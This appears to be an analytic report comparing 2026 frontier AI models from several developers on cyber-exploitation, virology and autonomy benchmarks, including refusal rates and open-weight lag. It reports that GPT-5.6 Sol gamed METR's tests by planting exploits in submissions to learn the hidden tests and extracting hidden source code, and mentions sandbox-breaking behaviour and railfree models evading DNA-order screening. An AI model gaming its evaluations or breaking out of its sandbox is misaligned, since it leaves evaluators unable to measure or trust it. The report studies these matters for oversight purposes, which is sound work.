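OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that at launch Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which gives models known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70%. OpenAI gave no score for any Mythos model, but Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitBench, so Anthropic's best model was probably a good deal closer to Astra than Opus 5 was.

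ExploitGym allows a more direct comparison. It covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software.

| Model | ExploitGym |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

The test's makers think only 60 to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires. If the true figure is 65%, Astra exploited about two-thirds of the exploitable flaws and Mythos 5.1 just under half. OpenAI removed the test's six-hour limit for its own two models, but reports that they work fast enough for this to make little difference.

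A perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive if Astra had seen the answers. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that once someone publishes a flaw and its fix, a model may succeed on this kind of test partly by remembering them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges this concern and describes a new version of the test with 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% in a run that hit fewer of the test's limits.

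The fall from 100% to 39% could be partly due to memory of the older flaws, but some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit fully, so the highest possible score is unknown. The comparison between the two OpenAI models is more useful. Astra did more than three times as well as Sol on flaws that neither was likely to have seen, and it used two previously unknown flaws in the process. This is good evidence of a real jump in ability, although there is no Anthropic score for comparison.

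Astra also did better in outside testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives it an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for Sol and the 36.7% that Anthropic had reported for Mythos 5 in June. Astra also solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber, while Sol solved 34. These challenges use real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular had sorted them by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate, as Sol solved 17% of the "Hard" challenges and 14% of the "Easy" ones. Neither model solved any in the top band, "Elite", and Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets.

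### The newest models

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a stronger model in November, and their published cyber results barely overlap.

The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2 is mostly about finding flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a test in which Anthropic had the model look for 1,829 already published flaws. It rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%, though memory could have helped both models. Mozilla's experience is more persuasive because it involved new flaws. Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1, even though earlier Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Finding flaws may have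 been the doubtful part of Anthropic's lead in April, but it looked much less doubtful by November.

The main evidence of GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability is a complete attack on a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced the network as a new test range called Zero Energy. Its design had passed a security review, and AISI had not deliberately planted any way to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models clearly outperformed Sol, but the results don't show which Astra model is more capable.

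The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models faced no security team, AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them a head start. Even so, Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

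These results don't allow a direct comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI, because AISI's published comparison on Zero Energy includes no Claude model and Mozilla's figures include no GPT model. The two companies could be equally capable, or each could lead in a different part of the work. Google's position is even less clear. Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero on CyScenarioBench is a year old, and Gemini 3.8 refused the attack tasks when the consulting firm Booz Allen tested it in the autumn. Neither result covers Gemini 4, Google's current flagship.

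### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted about four or five months. Mythos Preview reached Glasswing companies on April 7, and OpenAI saw Astra's results four months later, in the first week of August. The two models' releases were five months apart. This fits Epoch AI's June estimate that the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equaled four or five months of progress on the old trend.

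Anthropic's lead ended sooner on some tests. GPT-5.6 Sol roughly equalled Mythos 5.1 on ExploitGym before Astra appeared, although it was behind Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench. OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks in the summer and delayed parts of its release. Without those delays, the lead might have been a few weeks shorter.

These dates are for models that the companies chose to announce. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in some form before April, and it may have had a better model than Mythos 5.1 by August. The time gained by a halt at Anthropic alone would depend on what OpenAI had in training, which a government couldn't have learned from the public scores in April.

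### How far behind the open-weight models are

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use, and users can often remove its safeguards. A cybersecurity ability becomes available to everyone roughly when open-weight models catch up, so defenders have until then to prepare.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI matches each open model to an earlier closed model that performs similarly, then counts the months between their releases. On AISI's short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was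 five months behind on the short tasks, but on the range "The Last Ones" it did worse than a Claude model that was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier when it was released. The delay may therefore be longer for complete attacks than for separate skills, though AISI has few ranges and treats comparisons on them as weaker evidence.

Open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, and so may accept a lower success rate if the model can finish the range at all.

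In July it was unclear whether open models would also match the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, but by December one had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, though neither model finished the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the delay was about five months, roughly as long as OpenAI took to overtake Mythos Preview.

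AISI warns against applying its July estimate to abilities other than cybersecurity. Open models' five-month lag in hacking is not evidence that they are also five months behind in biology.

### What a harness does to a ranking

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index casts doubt on whether the model is the right thing to rank, as most of these comparisons assume. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the firm gave 18 American and Chinese models a computer to attack from and no supporting software. Half of the score was for finding flaws in programs without seeing their source code, and half was for how far the model got in breaking into a defended company network.

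Claude Mythos came first in September with 80 points. Grok-4.5 had 49, GPT-5.6 Sol had 46, and Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 had 38 each. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13, but it rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen later connected it to an attack harness, which gave it hacking tools and kept it on task.

That is a much bigger effect than the nearly 10 percentage points AISI gained from two weeks of work on a harness, but AISI was improving a harness that already worked, while Booz Allen went from nothing to a complete one. Mythos scored its 80 points without a harness, so the experiment shows that a harness can make up for what Sonnet 5 lacks, but not that the two models would be equal if both had one. With a harness, Mythos might score higher than Sonnet 5 again, or it might gain little because it can already plan and recover from mistakes by itself.

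Either way, a model's position in a ranking of bare models is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with it. A halt that applied only to the top few models in September's index would have missed Sonnet 5. Open-weight models may also be closer to the frontier than AISI's estimates suggest, because AISI made no special effort to maximize their performance and Booz Allen had not tried them with its best harnesses.

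The ranking also changed quickly. Booz Allen (2026) expanded the index to 30 models in October, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first. GPT-6.1 Sol was fourth, and the Chinese GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers, was seventh. In the network half of the test, the highest score for a Chinese model rose from 47 to 70, while the highest for an American model was 86. American models were still clearly better at finding flaws. GPT-6 Astra was not among the four newcomers to the top ten, so Anthropic's first place doesn't show which company had the stronger model.

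There is reason for some caution about this index. Booz Allen published it alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks, and its September report contradicted itself on one important result. The report gave all nine leading models tested a score of zero on a real flaw in a large software library, but then credited Anthropic's with spotting the flaw.

### Where Mythos's skill came from

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If this is right, any developer that keeps improving its coding models will eventually reach the same cyber threshold. Stopping only cybersecurity training would do little to prevent this, because Mythos Preview had hardly any such training.

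The timing of the other companies' progress is consistent with this. OpenAI and Moonshot, which both work hard on coding, reached similar levels within months. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra reported advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. But companies competing for the same customers might also be training on the same kinds of security task.

The scores in OpenAI's launch table fit the explanation less well. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all five public coding measures that OpenAI listed for both models, narrowly on some and by 15 points on Terminal-Bench. But Sol beat Opus 5 on ExploitGym, 30.3% to 22.0%, and on SRE-Bench, 55.9% to 12.5%. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. If exploit-writing simply came with coding ability, Opus 5 should have scored higher on these two tests as well.

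Safeguards might explain some of this. OpenAI used Mythos's scores on ExploitGym because Fable's safeguards would interfere, but it doesn't say whether Opus 5 ran with its own safeguards on. Refusals would lower Opus 5's cyber scores but not its coding scores. In Booz Allen's October test, Opus 5 didn't refuse, and it finished three places above GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model than the one that beat Opus 5 in OpenAI's table.

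## Biology in 2025 and 2026: a lead that changed hands

Developers rank differently in biology than in cybersecurity, and the biology ranking depends heavily on the choice of test. Most of the comparable evidence comes from question-and-answer benchmarks, which Epoch AI considers the only kind of evaluation that is easy to compare across companies. These benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. One of the most common is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics.

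### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 include a picture. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio removed any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web.

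SecureBio also gave the test to virologists, asking each only questions from the areas they considered their strongest. They averaged 22.1%. SecureBio thinks this is because each official answer is a consensus of several virologists, which a single virologist often misses. A language model has learned from papers, forums and patents by hundreds of specialists, so it may be better at guessing what they would agree on. The format can also lower scores, because SecureBio's multiple-response tests require a model to select every correct answer, which leaves much less room for lucky guesses than ordinary multiple choice.

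A high VCT score doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon. The test measures troubleshooting of standard techniques, and SecureBio left out material it judged too hazardous. Troubleshooting is useful to a vaccine researcher and could also be useful to someone trying to misuse a virus.

### The top scores

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 was well ahead of its rivals with 43.8%, and it outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. These were the main scores after that:

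| Model | Developer | Released | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | about 61% |

The Opus 4.5 score comes from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks results on this test, and the rest come from SecureBio. Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing because SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gives Gemini's rank but not its score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every virologist SecureBio had tested, and GPT-5.5 was the second. On these figures, the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, then probably to Google, and was back with OpenAI about a year after o3's release. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic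 shared the lead, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 together at the top of the chart in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

None of these leads was large. A straight line from o3's score to GPT-6.2 Astra's rises by about 0.9 points a month, and every model in the table scored within about three points of that line, or roughly three months of progress. No model was as far ahead of the trend on VCT as Mythos Preview was in cybersecurity, where it was about seven months ahead.

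### Grok's scores

xAI would be in first place if its own figures were comparable with SecureBio's. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a VCT score of 65.5%. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI, gives 67.4%, about six points above GPT-6.2 Astra.

But xAI ran the test itself, and its earlier results show how much scores depend on the method. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) used only the text questions, which make up less than a third of the test, and reported 61% for Grok 4.1 and 60% for the older Grok 4. Five months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) listed Grok 4 at 55% and Grok 4.20 at 54%. Every other biology, chemistry and cybersecurity score for Grok 4 that appears in both documents is the same, so xAI had evidently changed how it ran VCT. It may have added the picture questions, but it doesn't explain the difference.

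xAI says the VCT test it gave Grok 4.5 and 4.6 included images. It switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right way to measure ability, but it doesn't explain how it scored the answers. Its earlier model cards call VCT a multiple-choice test, and if xAI gave credit for partly correct selections, its scores would be higher than SecureBio's for the same answers. SecureBio tests models from nine companies with the same process and settings, so its scores are a much better basis for a ranking.

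Some independent evidence suggests that Grok 4.6 is strong in biology. *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model*, by the biology software company LatchBio, reports on 1,716 runs of short biology tasks and places Grok 4.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 averaged 53.5% on LatchBio's test of tracking disease outbreaks through genetic data, behind Opus 5 and ahead of Sol. So xAI is probably close to the leaders, but these results give little support to a six-point lead.

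### Different leaders on different biology tests

SecureBio also has several private tests, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes them as covering different capabilities. World Class Bio (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have, and models must write out their answers. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers general laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with a few viruses that experts consider especially worrying.

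SecureBio ran all of these on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On WCB, only three models beat it, and all three were older OpenAI models:

| Model | WCB, counting only answered questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, which put OpenAI clearly ahead of other companies in rare expert knowledge. However, OpenAI's newest model did worse than its predecessors in this area, though it was better at troubleshooting virology experiments.

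OpenAI had no such lead on ABC-Bench, a set of three agentic tasks in which a model uses biology software and writes code, including code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but didn't have the best score on any of them. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting a program with faulty indentation. Another company's models might therefore do well on ABC-Bench because of heavy training in agentic coding, even if they know no more biology than GPT-5.5.

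By the end of June, OpenAI's position had improved. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol beat every previously tested model on VCT, MBCT and WCB, but not on HPCT. Sol also matched or slightly beat every other model at rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, recovering 82% of the original tools' performance on average.

Sol scored 68% on WCB, about nine points above GPT-5.5 according to SecureBio. That implies GPT-5.5 scored about 59%, six points more than its pre-release version did in April. SecureBio doesn't explain this six-point difference, which is about as large as o3's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on VCT. A ranking based on one pre-release version of each model could easily put them in the wrong order.

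Scores on similar-sounding tests can move in opposite directions. xAI reported that Grok 4.6 scored 80.7% on practical laboratory questions from the LAB-Bench benchmark, up from 71.1% for Grok 4.5. On a related test of finding the most important mistake in a laboratory procedure, the score fell from 87.0% to 79.6%. If a company defined its biology threshold by a single test, the choice of test could determine whether a model crossed it.

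### What refusals do to a score

Biology tests have a further problem, which is that many models refuse to answer a large share of the questions. A tester can count each refusal as a wrong answer, which gives the raw score. Or the tester can leave refused questions out and calculate a *refusal-corrected score* from the rest:

corrected score = raw score / (1 − refusal rate)

GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, refused about 16% of WCB. Its score of 63.2%, corrected for refusals, is about ten points higher than GPT-5.5's, but its raw score, which counts refusals as wrong, is about 53%, roughly the same as GPT-5.5's.

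Claude Opus 4 is a more extreme case. It refused over 90% of HPCT questions, so its raw score had to be below 10%, which on its own would suggest very weak biology ability. But on the few questions it answered, it did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing.

Opus 4 also wasn't necessarily the best model on this test. If a model refuses 184 of 200 questions and gets 12 of the other 16 right, its raw score is 6% and its corrected score is 75%. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 6% to 98%. One more mistake among those 16 would also have cut the corrected score to 69%. SecureBio reduces the effect of luck by running each test at least ten times, but repetition doesn't help if the model keeps answering the same unrepresentative questions. A cautious model presumably answers the questions that look least dangerous, and those might be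 easier than the rest.

One partial remedy would be to compare all the models on only the questions Opus 4 answered, but it is better to test a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio calls such versions "railfree", and OpenAI has supplied them for its recent models. In SecureBio's test of whether a model can get past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, GPT-5.6 Sol refused outright with its safeguards on, while the railfree version set a record.

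Refusal correction also depends on recognising refusals, which is sometimes difficult. On ABLE, a protein-design test with nine tasks, GPT-5.5 often declined and then offered a supposedly safer alternative that solved the original problem. On one task it earned marks despite including a refusal in every run, so SecureBio had no refusal-free runs from which to calculate a corrected score.

Companies also differ greatly in how cautious their models are. SecureBio measures this with BioTIER, a set of 542 harmless and hazardous biology prompts. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the least cautious model refused under 10% of the hazardous prompts and the most cautious refused almost all of them. A model's caution can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered about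 37% of the harmless prompts in October and about 57% in early November. A rise of several points in a company's raw biology score may therefore only mean that the company loosened its safeguards.

A railfree score is the best evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold based on ability. A corrected score is the next best, provided the model answered most of the test.

### Questions that still separate the models

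Models now answer many older biology questions correctly almost every time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, used item response theory to find out which tasks still reveal differences between models. The ECI uses the same kind of curve for whole benchmarks. In a common version of the theory, *P* is a model's chance of answering a question correctly, *α* is the question's slope, and the information the question gives about the model is:

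information = α² × P × (1 − P)

A question gives the most information when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. It gives about a fifth as much when the chance is 95%, and about a twenty-fifth as much at 99%.

Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks were no longer informative, but a harder group still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks of the kind researchers think matter for real-world risk. A benchmark's average score can hide differences on these tasks. Suppose every leading model gets the same 80 of 100 questions right, and on the other 20, one model gets 10 right and another gets 16. Their overall scores of 90% and 96% look almost the same, but the second model solved 60% more of the difficult questions.

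Some of these benchmarks had shown signs of saturation more than a year earlier. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight benchmarks and found that scores on several, including the biology part of WMDP, had levelled off well below 100%. This suggests that some of the official answers are wrong. In xAI's cards, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 score 90.9% and 90.0% on that part of WMDP, and both score 93.8% on BixBench, a test of computational biology.

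The best evidence that dangerous biology knowledge rises with general capability comes from Ren and colleagues, who measured that knowledge with WMDP. Their result still holds for the models they studied, but WMDP can no longer show whether one current flagship model is more dangerous than another.

Models still have room to improve on VCT from 61%, though the highest score they could achieve in practice is unknown. SecureBio has found a few questions on which models consistently disagree with the official answer, and some of the official answers may be wrong. It has also made an updated version, VCT-v2, on which shortcuts are less likely to work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably don't account for much of its score.

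### Biology and cybersecurity in spring 2026

In April 2026, biology and cybersecurity had different leaders, at least among the models that outsiders had tested:

| Developer | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 led VCT with 52.0% | GPT-5.5 was four or five months behind the leader |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to outscore every virologist on VCT | Gemini 3 Pro completed no attacks on CyScenarioBench |
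| xAI | Grok 4.20 scored 54% on VCT in xAI's own run | Grok 4.20 scored 53% on Cybench |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 had scored 48% on VCT in November | Mythos Preview led clearly |

Google's results differ the most between biology and cybersecurity. One of its models did better than every expert in virology troubleshooting, while the previous version scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks. The test's all-or-nothing scoring partly explains the zero, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed over a quarter of the same attacks. Google was therefore far behind Anthropic in cybersecurity but at least close to the lead in biology.

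xAI's figures also suggest a smaller gap in biology than in cybersecurity. Grok 4.20's VCT score was close to GPT-5.5's, although the usual doubt about xAI's method applies. On Cybench, it solved about half of the problems at a time when Mythos Preview was solving nearly all of them. xAI concluded that the model was not beyond the frontier in cybersecurity.

It is much less clear whether Anthropic was weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. SecureBio's discussion of its April results doesn't mention Mythos Preview, the model that led in cybersecurity, so the biology ranking probably leaves it out. Mythos Preview may well have beaten GPT-5.5 on VCT too. Anthropic's older models were not far behind OpenAI's, and Opus 4 had done well on the questions it didn't refuse.

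The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that a company can be near the front in biology and well behind in cybersecurity, but weak evidence for the reverse. A halt in April that covered only the leader in cybersecurity would have stopped Anthropic but not OpenAI or Google, whose models were the first two to outscore all of SecureBio's virologists.

### A large jump in hacking and a small one in virology

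Comparing successive models from one company avoids the problem of rivals missing from the data. Irregular found that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench more than doubled between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. VCT scores rose by only about four percentage points, from roughly 54% to 58%. That gain took less than three months, which is only slightly faster than the usual pace on VCT, while the jump in hacking was large enough that OpenAI paused some of Astra's training.

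This is the best evidence so far that a cyber trigger can occur without a similar jump in biology. It doesn't show that biology capabilities were safe or had stopped improving. Astra was better than Sol in both domains, as one would expect if general capability explained part of the change.

Biology progress was even less consistent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio found no distinct step change:

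| Test | Change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| VCT | Up about 3 points |
| HPCT | Up modestly |
| MBCT | Down |
| WCB | Down |
| Advanced Screening Evasion, railfree | Down from 72.8% to 69.8% |

The small rise on VCT may not mean much. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model and different safeguards, and their scores ranged from about 59% to 62%, a spread as large as the model's improvement over its predecessor. The falls on other tests may also be partly noise, but they make it hard to argue that every new flagship is more dangerous in every part of biology.

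SecureBio's most important finding about GPT-6.2 Astra was that an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests on the screening test when OpenAI's separate biology filters were switched off. Earlier pre-release models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The help available from the model without those filters therefore changed greatly within weeks, while its biology ability was about the same as its predecessor's.

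Troubleshooting ability also differs from the ability to invent new threats. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science used a railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The experts concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new kinds of threat. The exercise was a small pilot, and OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons, but it suggests that a model could approach a threshold like Anthropic's CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons, while remaining well short of CB-2, which concerns new ones.

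### Whether biology will follow cybersecurity

SecureBio expects biology to have its own sudden breakthrough. In August 2026, its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argued that cyber capabilities had arrived first and that biology was catching up. The argument was based partly on a chart relating models' cyber and biology capabilities and on SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several biology benchmarks using the same method as the ECI. Scores on the index have risen over successive generations of models, although some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more.

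The trend is a good reason to expect later models to be more capable in biology, but a weaker reason to expect a jump like the one in April, because steady improvement in both domains could produce the pattern in SecureBio's chart. VCT scores have risen fairly steadily since o3, with no obvious jumps corresponding to the largest cyber jumps of 2026.

SecureBio also thinks that a dangerous level of biology ability would be harder to recognise. A model that finds a software flaw can attack it immediately, whereas someone with a model's advice about a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. SecureBio therefore expects the danger to increase gradually, without a clear threshold. A developer could see slightly worrying results for several months without an obvious moment to stop.

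Open-weight models may also catch up soon after any such moment. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capabilities, close to the lower end of AISI's estimate for cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on BioTIER refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts.

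## Autonomous work and AI research: equal on the index, unequal on the job

Testers measure autonomy mainly by the length of the tasks a model can finish alone and by how well it does AI research. Models have improved very quickly at long tasks that a computer can check. Even the best models still fall short on work that needs a person's judgement, and when two models have nearly the same general capability, one can do much better than the other at this work.

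### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

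For most tasks, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human needs and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve amounts to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The number β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 1 would have an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour one. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, would therefore be three hours.

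A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, which the curve doesn't show. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model that gets better at hacking will therefore score higher on this measure of autonomy, so some of the connection between cybersecurity and autonomy comes from the choice of tasks. METR's estimates for other fields show similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If a model has a 12-hour horizon in programming, a hundredfold difference would leave it with about seven minutes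 in another field.

### Estimates for the leading models

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval is so wide because the best models had nearly saturated the tests. METR had enlarged its task set in January, but only 31 of the 228 tasks took a human eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had also guessed the human times for many of the longest tasks.

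OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, had a time horizon of 11.3 hours by METR's usual method, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. That is nearly the same as Opus 4.6's, but the intervals are so wide that either model could be well ahead. Anthropic also had a stronger model by then, Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

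METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra expected the best time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours.

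Faisal also reports that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer four months behind the leader would have a horizon a little under half as long. This is a large difference in task length, but a rival could close it in about the time OpenAI took to overtake Anthropic in cybersecurity.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That error alone could put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. It would shift every company's models in the same direction, so it matters more for a threshold set in hours than for a ranking.

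Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score

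The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol had a bigger problem than a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

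| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as failures probably underestimates Sol if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives a model credit for breaking the test rather than doing the work. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

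A regulator with a threshold of 40 hours would have placed Sol far below or far above it, depending on the rule for counting cheating. That rule is hard to choose because some of the cheating was itself hacking. Finding and exploiting a bug in a test environment is evidence of a cyber capability, even when it doesn't show the model's skill at the task METR had set.

METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. The conclusion was reasonable, but it relied more on OpenAI's information and less on METR's own test than an outsider would want.

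### Tasks without a clear right answer

A time horizon of a week is less impressive if it applies only to tasks whose answers software can check. METR's November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

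The usual explanation is that RL works best when results are quick to check, and it may take months to tell whether a new research direction works. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reports that leading agents perform poorly on open-ended research, but leaves open whether AI must overcome this obstacle before it can improve itself without people.

METR judged Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that software can check, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

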